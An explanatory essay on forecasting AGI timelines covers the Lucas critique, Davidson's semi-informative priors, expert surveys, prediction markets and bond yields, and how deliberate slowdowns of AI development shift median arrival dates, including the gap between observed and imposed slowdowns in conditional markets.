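Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why such a plan could fail. Workers and employers had formed their habits under the old policy. If a government deliberately kept inflation high, they would come to expect it, and workers would demand higher wages to compensate. Inflation would stay high, but unemployment would return to roughly its old level. The *Lucas critique* is the general point that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change how they decide.

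A chart of AI progress over time has the same problem. Its slope depends on both the function *f*, which turns inputs into progress, and the reaction function *g*, which determines the inputs. If investors or governments change how they respond to AI, the slope changes even though the technology is the same. A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon trend therefore assumes that companies will keep adding computing power, staff and data at about the recent rate.

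Lucas proposed estimating things that a new policy would not change, such as people's preferences, and calculating their behaviour from those. Whitfill and colleagues took a step in this direction by separating the effect of computing power from the growth in computing power. But the effect they estimated could change if companies began dividing their chips differently.

Forecasters can also keep re-estimating the slope. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, because METR had revised its tasks and new models had kept up the faster trend. But new estimates reflect a change in decisions only after it has affected finished models. If funders cut their budgets today, companies would still release models trained on chips they already had, and the trend would not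 appear to slow for some time.

### Inputs that grew together

To predict the effect of a single decision, a forecaster needs to know how much each input contributes. Past data can't show this if the inputs always grew together.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that every year a company's computing power doubles twice, its staff doubles once, and its models' time horizon doubles twice. Let *a* be the number of horizon doublings that come from one doubling of computing power, and *b* the number that come from one doubling of staff. The data then give:

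2*a* + *b* = 2

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values fit the past perfectly. They give different answers if funders halve the growth of computing power, so that it doubles only once a year, while hiring continues:

| Explanation of past progress | *a* | *b* | Horizon doublings per year after the cut | Time to reach a milestone four doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
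| Only computing power matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| Both matter | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 years 8 months |
| Only staff matter | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |

Without the cut, all three explanations imply that the milestone is two years away, so a forecaster who only extends the trend has no reason to choose between them. Ten more years of similar data wouldn't distinguish them, because each year would produce the same equation again, a problem statisticians call *collinearity*.

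The inputs don't grow in perfect step, so the data contain some information about each one's separate effect, but usually not much. A period in which only one input changed would be more useful. American export controls came close to producing one, because they limited Chinese companies' access to chips but not their hiring. But those companies also learn from American models, so it is hard to tell how much their own researchers achieved with fewer chips.

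### Base rates

A base-rate forecast relies on how long people have tried and failed to build AGI, rather than on how AI works. The usual method is *Laplace's rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated by calculating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the rule to AGI. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before the first trial every chance from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After *n* failures, the rule puts the chance of failing again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To find the chance of failing in all of the next *m* trials, one multiplies the chances together, and nearly everything cancels:

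(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

chance of AGI in the next *m* trials = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years without AGI therefore give a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, that it will arrive in the next ten years.

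This calculation depends on an unstated assumption about funding, because it gives a year in the 1970s, when British funders were withdrawing their support, the same weight as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If each trial is instead a fixed amount of research, and the next decade brings as much research as all previous decades combined, then *m* equals *n* and the rule gives a chance of about 50%. This higher figure uses the same history of failure, but it also requires a forecast of how much research people will pay for.

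Davidson found an even wider gap when estimating, from the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20% when each trial was a calendar year and 71% when each trial was a year of work by one researcher. The 71% figure depends on researchers doing about two and a half times as much work in those 16 years as in the previous 64.

### Davidson's choice of unit

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule for forecasting AGI because its early forecasts are absurdly optimistic. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Its forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Using trials of one month instead of one year would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, and using trials of two years would have lowered it to 83%.

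Davidson's *semi-informative priors* replace the initial 50% with a much smaller chance, 1/*N*, based on common sense and the history of other technologies. In the version Davidson prefers, the formula becomes:

chance of AGI in the next *m* trials = *m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1)

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice for calendar years is *N* = 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. As Davidson says, the evidence for 300 is weak. Values from 100 to 1,000 also seem reasonable, and they give probabilities between 1.5% and 9%. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a stricter standard than "most economically valuable work".

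For research effort, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. This assumes that discoveries get harder to make, so a year of one person's work counts for less as the total grows. If the total grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

Davidson then needs a chance of success for these new trials. The historical comparisons behind *N* = 300 involved fields that were growing, so Davidson sets the chance to give the same 4.2% if AI research grows at a typical rate. For this Davidson uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. AI research has grown faster than that. The number of AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, which puts roughly two and a half times as many trials into each year. The answer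 therefore depends on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of AI research | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 11% |

Each row is based on the assumption of constant growth from 1956 to 2036. If total research had grown by 11% a year until 2020 and by 3% a year afterwards, the same method would give about 2.4%. That is lower than any figure in the table, because the rapid growth would have produced many failed trials and the slow growth would add few new ones.

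Davidson also tries computing power as the unit, counting each 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop an AI system as a trial. A year contains about 139 trials if that amount quadruples and about 70 if it doubles, so an investor's decision to slow from quadrupling to doubling halves the number of trials that year. This version gives a central estimate of 15%, partly because it makes more sense to start counting later, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Davidson initially gives a tenth of the weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible and splits the rest equally among calendar years, research and computing power. After allowing for the failure to build AGI so far, the combined chance by 2036 is about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

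A reader's comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson argues that the method doesn't need trials, because one can read the final curve directly as an estimate of how much time, research or computing power AGI might take. This answers the objection, but the forecaster still has to choose a unit and predict how much of it people will supply.

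The method also deliberately leaves out what AI can do. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who receives only yearly reports on inputs and the news that AGI does not yet exist. That person would know nothing about coding agents or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Davidson's 8% is a starting point for considering such evidence.

### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the one that AI Impacts, a research group, has run several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median dates for machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Both dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the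 respondents answered before companies released reasoning models or coding agents.

Before giving dates for the tasks, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the same wording in their 2012–2013 survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that their respondents' overall median was 2040.

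That assumption clearly excludes events such as a world war that closes the laboratories, but whether it excludes a deliberate slowdown is less clear. A treaty limiting the training of large AI models would not affect most of science, and a respondent who thought it wise would be unlikely to call it negative. Some respondents probably allowed for a slowdown and others did not, so the median may mix forecasts that assume no slowdown with forecasts that take every possibility into account.

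The survey also covered 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, and respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. Their forecasts still depend on all the decisions made before that choice. For example, what the best-resourced laboratory can do in 2035 depends on how much investors spend before then.

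The question about occupations did not include the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap between the medians, but they mention this difference as one possible reason. It probably accounts for little of the gap, since respondents would have to expect enormous disruption to give dates that much later. The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider several specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last that machines could do.

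Other changes in wording also had large effects. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the others gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed years. The first method implied that machines would be able to do every task in 17 years, and the second implied 34. Because wording affected the answers this much, they can't show how much respondents allowed for a change in funding or policy.

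### More recent surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a further round in 2024, with results still to come. Newer answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters who answer questions about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its answers from April and May 2026.

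The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

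A reader could easily take 2050 for the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But it applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% marks, in about 2057. (This treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

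The published wording does not tell the experts to rule out disruptions, so their answers should allow for treaties, wars and investment crashes. They should also allow for a company deciding not to sell AGI, because a system kept for the company's own research would not be commercially available. The question differs from the earlier survey's in the abilities it covers, the people who answered it and the assumptions it makes about future decisions. The closeness of 2050 to the earlier survey's 2047 is therefore not evidence that expert opinion stayed the same for three years.

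### What respondents can know about funding and policy

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's progress. Researchers can judge which problems in their field look hard, and may know something about their employer's plans, but they have no special knowledge of interest rates in 2029 or which bills a legislature will pass.

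In a smaller survey at the start of 2025, forecasters predicted that year's AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmarks, underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Revenue affects how much companies can invest, and public concern affects whether governments step in. The group therefore predicted the technology better than it predicted two of the main influences on people's decisions about it, though one year and a handful of questions are too little evidence for a general rule.

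Forecast dates also depend on who responds to the survey. In the 2025 group, the median forecast for when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect such AI by 2040 and think it could have terrible consequences. People with these views may be more likely to answer a survey about AI progress, and they may share assumptions about how investors and governments will behave.

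AI researchers have inside knowledge of some future decisions because they will make those decisions themselves. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A forecaster could use this as evidence about how researchers might vote, lobby or choose employers. It is weaker evidence that development will slow, since most researchers do not control budgets or laws, and people often keep doing work that they would like everyone to stop.

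### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price gives a rough probability. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, instead submit probabilities directly and compete for accuracy without staking money. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s, and that forecasts based on Metaculus's definitions have moved from about 50 years away to five, counting from 2025.

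A prediction market question about when AGI will arrive is settled by what happens, not by what was technically possible. If a treaty delays AGI past the question's deadline, people who bet on AGI arriving by then lose, even if it could have been built in time. A careful trader therefore allows for slowdowns unless the question's rules exclude them, and the price combines beliefs about technology with beliefs about politics.

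Suppose a contract on AGI by 2031 costs 47.5 cents and pays a dollar. Traders may think that AGI has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 25% likely:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

The same price would result if traders thought AGI had only a 50% chance without a slowdown and no chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 5%. An official who wanted to know how fast the technology could advance could not tell from the price which of these beliefs traders held.

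Market prices are less reliable when the deadline is distant. If a trader pays 50 cents for a contract that has a 60% chance of paying a dollar in nine years, the expected return is 20%, or about 2% a year. Most people with money to invest can do better elsewhere, so the price may stay too low. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, also has little reason to tie up savings in a bet that pays out only when AGI arrives. Metaculus users don't have to tie up money, but they still wait years to learn whether a long-range forecast was right.

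### Interest rates

Some economists have tried to infer AI timelines from bond markets, which are far larger than prediction markets. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first circulated in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish observed that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. Inflation-adjusted long-term rates were low at the time, so the economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

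The argument uses a standard equation from growth theory, which in simplified form is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death from AI + θ × expected growth

Impatience is how strongly people prefer to have things now. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

A single interest rate can't separate these causes. For illustration, take impatience of 1% a year and θ equal to 1. A real rate of 5% on a 30-year bond is then consistent with very different beliefs:

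| Expected growth | Yearly risk of death from AI | Real rate on a 30-year bond | Real rate on a 10-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% throughout | None | 5% | 5% |
| 2% throughout | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% for 20 years, then 8% | None | 5% | 3% |

Comparing the rates on bonds of different maturities helps with timing, since only the belief in a late boom gives the shorter bond a lower rate than the longer one. The comparison does not distinguish steady growth from a steady risk of extinction.

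Decisions make interest rates even harder to interpret. Rates would be low if investors expected governments to delay AGI for decades, even if the technology could advance quickly. They would also be low if investors expected AGI soon but thought it would do little for growth, or if they had never thought about AGI. High rates are ambiguous too, because AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres, which can push rates up even when lenders expect nothing extraordinary. Higher rates then make data centres more expensive, so interest rates affect AI progress and may also forecast it.

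### When individual choices are replaceable

People who rely on trend lines can point out that the time horizon kept doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. During that period the American government restricted chip exports to China, and OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days. Forecasters who had tried to predict the effect of each event might have done worse than those who extended the line.

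Competition may explain the stability. If one company cancels a project, its customers can buy from a rival, its investors can fund that rival and its frustrated researchers can move there. Individual choices are then *replaceable*, because someone else soon does much the same thing. *Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees signed, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone.

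Separate decisions can also average out. If ten companies contribute equally to progress and each has an independent 10% chance of stopping for a year, one stops on average. The chance that at least half stop in the same year is about 0.16%, so a forecaster can ignore it. If the companies instead stop only for a shared reason, such as a new law or a financial crash, and that reason also has a 10% chance of occurring, the average loss is the same, but there is a 10% chance that all the work stops at once.

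Replaceability, the idea that other companies will do what one company declines to do, is a good assumption when several companies are at a similar stage, decide independently and can get the chips, money and staff that another gives up. The assumption works less well when they all depend on one supplier. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and no rival could quickly replace its factories. The assumption also works less well when the leader is far ahead, because its rivals would need a long time to do what it declined to do.

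New research directions are another exception. Many companies can build the next larger language model, but if only a few people are pursuing an idea, there may be no one to continue it if they stop. Chollet's complaint about language models implies that competition can make this worse by drawing every company towards the same method.

The trend was also less steady than the long-run average suggests, because horizons have grown about twice as fast among models released since 2024. Competition may have prevented a slowdown without keeping the pace constant.

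Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from the agreement among surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but survey respondents and traders can see the same rising investment that modellers put into their equations. A lasting fall in investment could therefore make all three kinds of forecast wrong.

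A trend's past stability is weakest as evidence about events that have never happened. No government has yet enforced a worldwide limit on AI research, so there is no record of how the trend would respond to one. Because such a limit would bind all competitors at once, the rivals who normally step in when one developer stops would have to stop too.

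## Forecasts with and without a slowdown

To allow for a slowdown, a forecaster has to predict people's decisions as well as technical progress. It helps to estimate first when AGI would arrive if nobody slowed development, and then how likely a slowdown is and how much delay it would cause. Combining these estimates gives an all-things-considered forecast.

The AI Futures Project publishes only forecasts that assume no slowdown. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its forecasters consider this more informative than trying to allow for every possible degree of slowdown. Readers can then adjust these forecasts for their own view of the politics without redoing the modelling. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 a little below 50%, separately mentions that collective action by companies or governments would make such dates later.

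### Adding a possible delay

Suppose a no-slowdown forecast gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI by exactly one year. If the slowdown happens, AGI arrives by the end of 2027 only if it would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2026. The combined chances are:

by the end of 2027: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

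by the end of 2028: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

Without a slowdown, the median was the end of 2027. The combined forecast puts the probability at 41% by that date and 74% by the end of 2028. If the probability rises evenly during 2028, it reaches 50% a little over three months into the year, so the median moves later by that much.

The most likely political outcome is still no delay. A forecaster who assumed that outcome would have left the median at the end of 2027.

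With a 40% chance of the same slowdown, the figures for 2027 and 2028 fall to 32% and 68%, and the median moves six months. Two forecasters who agree about the technology but disagree about politics, with one giving the slowdown a 20% chance and the other 40%, would therefore publish medians about three months apart.

### The Swift Centre forecast

In December 2026 a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated the chance that a deliberate slowdown, or "pacing", would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. The forecasters gave one set of estimates for pacing that the US government requires and another for any deliberate pacing, including voluntary measures. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned the forecasts, and Oscar reports the results on its behalf in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

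Their pooled forecast gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more. The median delay was about four months, but a few long delays raised the mean to about eight. If the delays shorter than a year average four months, the longer ones must average about two years.

Oscar then added these delays to the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecasts. For each of the group's forecasters, Oscar took the model's August distribution for TED-AI, shifted it to match the forecaster's November update, and added a random delay from the panel's distribution to each simulated arrival date. The delays moved the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later, depending on the forecaster.

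The median date moved by more than the median delay of four months. The same thing happened in the hypothetical example, where the median date moved even though the median delay was zero. Long delays push some early arrivals past the old median, so the median date depends on the whole range of delays. When a forecast gives similar probabilities to the months around its median, the median date moves by about the mean delay.

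These are Oscar's own estimates, which the AI Futures Project has not endorsed. They may also count some delay twice, because the November forecasts already assume that pacing will continue at its recent level. Some of the panel thought existing voluntary measures might already have ensured a month of delay.

A change of this size could affect people's plans. Oscar gives the example of someone whose estimate of the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% to about 40% because of pacing. For that person, work that is useful only if TED-AI has not arrived by then becomes about twice as valuable.

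The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would turn into a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of the disagreement came from different views on how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed alone, and on whether the two countries would reach an agreement. Oscar wonders whether the panel underestimated the chance that a short pause would give people time to organise a longer one.

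They also expected that longer delays would need government action, because one or two companies can slow down by themselves but a wider group would struggle to coordinate. They thought American states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause major delays. Federal pacing would need the support of the President or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress.

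The panel split over whether the US government would cause a delay of at least one month. Four forecasters put the chance at 25% to 30%, and four put it at 55% to 70%. Those who gave the lower estimates tended to expect TED-AI soonest.

### Slowdowns that never end

The mean delay of eight months makes sense only if every slowdown ends. If a government banned AGI permanently and enforced the ban, the delay would never end, so an average that included it would be undefined.

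The mean arrival date depends on an arbitrary choice if AGI might never arrive. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a permanent ban prevents it. To calculate a mean, a forecaster would have to invent an arrival date for those futures. Using 2100 would make the mean about a year and a half later, while using 3000 would make it more than 19 years later.

A median avoids this problem because it does not depend on how late the latest possible arrival dates are. In the example above, a 2% chance of a permanent ban would move the no-slowdown median by less than two weeks. However, a median exists only if AGI has at least a 50% chance of ever arriving.

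Forecasters sometimes average arrival dates over only the futures in which AGI arrives, which can make a ban appear to bring AGI forward. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2040, which gives a mean of 2034. If a permanent ban prevents half of the 2040 arrivals, the mean of the remaining dates is 2032, even though AGI doesn't arrive sooner in any future. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by also giving the chance that AGI ever arrives.

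### Whether fast progress makes a slowdown likelier

Oscar's calculation makes the simplifying assumption that pacing is equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. Pacing could be more likely if progress is slow, because governments would have more time to understand AI and pass laws, or if progress is fast, because governments would be more alarmed and have a stronger reason to act.

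The example shows how much this matters. Call a future "fast" if AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and "slow" otherwise. Half of all futures are fast, so several combinations give the same overall 20% chance of a slowdown:

| Chance of a one-year slowdown | AGI by end of 2027 | AGI by end of 2028 | Median moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every future | 41% | 74% | 3.3 months |
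| 30% in fast futures, 10% in slow ones | 36.5% | 77% | 4 months |
| 10% in fast futures, 30% in slow ones | 45.5% | 71% | 2.1 months |

If slowdowns are more likely in fast futures, the simple calculation gives too high a figure for 2027, because slowdowns postpone more of the arrivals that would have come that year. But its figure for 2028 is too low, because AGI still arrives by the end of 2028 in a fast future, even after a year's delay.

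Oscar expects the extra time in slow futures to matter more than the extra alarm in fast ones. If that is right, the median forecast for TED-AI probably moves by somewhat less than the calculated seven to nine months, as in the last row of the table.

The split in the Swift Centre panel is weak evidence for this view. The forecasters with the shortest timelines gave government action the lowest chance, but only eight people took part, and differences between forecasters do not show how any one of them would change the chance of a slowdown on learning that progress was fast.

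By contrast, Metaculus users thought restrictions were more likely if AI progressed quickly. They put the chance of US restrictions on computing power before 2050 at 30% if AI matches human intelligence by 2040, and at 15% if it does not. However, the restrictions could come after AI reaches human level, too late to delay it.

The balance may also depend on who acts. A company can pause training within days of an incident, as OpenAI did in September 2026. A bill such as California's SB 27 takes months to come into force, and a treaty can take years. Fast progress might therefore make short company pauses more likely and long government delays less likely, in which case a single correction for speed would be wrong for both.

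### Observing a slowdown and imposing one

If slowdowns are more common in futures where AI advances quickly, news of a slowdown gives a forecaster a reason to move the AGI date later, because the slowdown delays AGI, and a reason to move it earlier, because the slowdown is evidence that AGI was close.

A stronger version of the example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 36% in fast futures and 4% in slow ones, which again averages 20%. Out of 1,000 futures:

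- 500 are fast, and 180 of these have a slowdown
- 500 are slow, and 20 of these have a slowdown

AGI arrives by the end of 2028 in 180 of the 200 futures with a slowdown (90%), despite the delay. It also arrives by then in 608 of the 800 futures without a slowdown (76%). These are the 320 fast futures and the 288 slow ones in which AGI arrives during 2028.

Suppose instead that a government could impose the same one-year delay in every future. Only the 500 fast futures would then have AGI by the end of 2028. If the government could prevent every slowdown, 800 futures would have AGI by that date.

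| | AGI by end of 2028 with a slowdown | AGI by end of 2028 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown observed | 90% | 76% |
| Slowdown imposed | 50% | 80% |

In this example, slowing down always delays AGI by a year, but someone who compared the observed futures might conclude that it brings AGI forward. Statisticians write the chance of an outcome *A* after observing *B* as P(*A* | *B*), and the chance after someone brings *B* about as P(*A* | do(*B*)). A government deciding whether to slow AI needs the figures for an imposed slowdown, while an investor who has just heard that a slowdown is coming needs those for an observed one.

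The phrase "assuming no slowdown" can cause the same confusion. If it means that somebody prevents every slowdown, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 50%. If it means counting only the futures where no slowdown happens, the chance is 40%, because this excludes many of the fast futures. The AI Futures Project's wording, that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", suggests the first meaning.

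The simple calculation at the start of this section multiplied the 50% version by the 80% chance of no slowdown. That works only if slowdowns are equally likely in fast and slow futures. Otherwise the forecaster has to use the chance within each observed group, which in this example is 40% without a slowdown and 9% with one. The combined chance by the end of 2027 is then about 34%, compared with 41% in the simple calculation.

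### Slowdowns after accidents

Futures with a slowdown may also differ from those without one in other ways, for example because an accident happened first. Some of the Swift Centre forecasters thought government action was more likely after an AI-caused catastrophe. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a similar view among participants in an earlier workshop organised by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). They put the chance of US restrictions on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% if none did. The deadline for both forecasts has passed, and only five or six people answered a typical question.

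If a law slows AI development after a serious accident, the accident itself could also affect the forecast. The models might be more capable than people had thought, which would mean AGI was nearer. Customers and investors might also withdraw, which would delay AGI even without a new law. A forecaster who looked only at the date AGI arrived in such futures could not tell how much of the delay came from the law.

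The same connection affects estimates of danger. Oscar thinks it would be too pessimistic to multiply the chance of major pacing by the risk of extinction with pacing, do the same for no pacing, and add the results. Major warnings, and the pacing that follows, are more likely in more dangerous futures, so futures without pacing are somewhat safer than average.

### Conditional prediction questions

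In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on what will happen if a stated condition is met, such as a government adopting a particular policy. The organiser returns their money if the condition is not met. For example, traders could bet in one market on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2028 if the United States adopts a slowdown, and in another on whether it will arrive by then without one.

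The prices measure what traders expect to observe. In the example with 1,000 futures, perfectly informed traders would pay 90 cents in the slowdown market and 76 cents in the other. An official who interpreted the difference as the effect of the policy would reject a slowdown because it seemed to make AGI arrive sooner.

Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* uses a hypothetical treaty on carbon emissions to illustrate the same problem. Suppose the treaty does nothing, but rising emissions frighten voters into demanding it. Traders will correctly expect higher emissions if the treaty is adopted, so market prices will make the treaty appear to raise emissions.

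Asking forecasters directly leaves the same ambiguity. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve the software around them if governments did not restrict how AI programs call language models, and a 67% chance if governments did. Aldred inferred that making such restrictions more likely could have a large effect. That inference holds if the participants imagined a government imposing the restrictions on an otherwise unchanged world. But if they imagined the events that would lead a government to adopt the restrictions, those events may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

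Dynomight suggests several ways to better estimate a policy's effect. One is to ask about a decision made soon and a much later outcome, such as a slowdown next month and AGI by 2030. The outcome then can't cause the decision. But both could still have a common cause, for example if officials have seen an unreleased model that traders don't know about.

Another is to run separate markets for different circumstances. In the example, traders could bet separately on fast and slow futures:

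| | AGI by end of 2028 with a slowdown | AGI by end of 2028 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fast futures | 100% | 100% |
| Slow futures | 0% | 60% |
| Average, giving each half the weight | 50% | 80% |

The averages match the effect of an imposed slowdown. To use this method, the organisers would need a measure of speed they could check before the decision, such as METR's time horizon on a particular date. Dynomight is sceptical because the organisers would also have to account for everything else that affects both the decision and the outcome, which is usually difficult and sometimes impossible.

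Randomisation works more reliably. The organiser could announce that they will roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1, a coin flip will make the decision and the bets will count. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker can choose freely, even by looking at the prices. Since the coin flip has nothing to do with AI progress, the prices show the policy's effect. However, a government is unlikely to let a coin flip decide whether to pause AI.

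### Letting the market choose

A government might instead promise to follow whichever policy the markets favour, as the economist Robin Hanson has long proposed under the name *futarchy*. A later essay by Dynomight, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that this does not solve the problem, even though accidents and private information could then influence the decision only through the prices.

The essay uses an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Contracts on each coin pay a dollar for heads, but the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price when trading closes, and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice, yet a trader who expects others to discover the truth about coin B should pay more for coin B. The trader will win if coin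 B always lands heads, and will get a refund if it always lands tails, because its price will fall once others find out.

Bolton Bailey tested this with a real market in which traders learned the truth about coin B 24 hours before closing. According to Dynomight, traders bid coin B far above coin A even though everyone knew coin A was more likely to land heads.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices can be badly biased but thinks organisers can avoid this. The bias appears when the decision depends on information that comes out after traders set prices. He therefore says organisers should announce the decision just before making it and let people with inside information trade. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a new market at each possible time, with waiting as one of the options.

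These conditions would be hard to meet for an AI slowdown. Companies, legislatures and foreign governments would make parts of the decision over months, and an accident could change it at any point. Officials with secret information about AI would probably not be free to trade on it.

Hanson also suggests a less disruptive kind of randomisation in Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*. He proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise have adopted, because skipping a planned change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one. Randomness can also improve forecasters' incentives. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters do not always have an incentive to report honestly if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, but a partly random rule can give them one.

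The Swift Centre panel estimated the delay directly instead of using conditional markets. Its forecasters compared the date of TED-AI after pacing with the date on which it would otherwise have arrived. Governments need this estimate, but nobody can check it directly because the second date will never be observed. Observers can check whether a slowdown happens, what it requires and when TED-AI arrives, so a forecaster who publishes separate predictions for these events can at least learn whether the political part of the forecast was accurate.

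## Comparing rival timeline claims

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. These dates span 13 years, partly because the three used different milestones and statistics. Readers have to convert the forecasts to the same milestone and statistic before they can tell how much the three disagree.

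### Matching the claims

Two timeline claims are comparable only if they share the same:

- milestone
- statistic, such as the median, the most likely year or the chance of arrival by an early date
- assumption about slowdowns
- date of statement

People give timelines for very different milestones. Mowshowitz lists six, ranging from the first AI with a particular ability to the death of every human.

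Readers can also easily confuse the probability that a system will arrive by a given date with a forecaster's median arrival date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. A headline saying that Christiano expects this within a year would misstate his view, since on these figures he thinks it is twice as likely not to happen by then. Someone with a median of 2029 could give the same one-in-three chance.

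When a forecast was made matters because forecasts have changed quickly. In October 2025, the forecast for the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) was October 2033. Within a year, Metaculus users had moved it to November 2030. Anyone who compared the older crowd forecast with a new expert forecast would find three years of disagreement that no longer existed.

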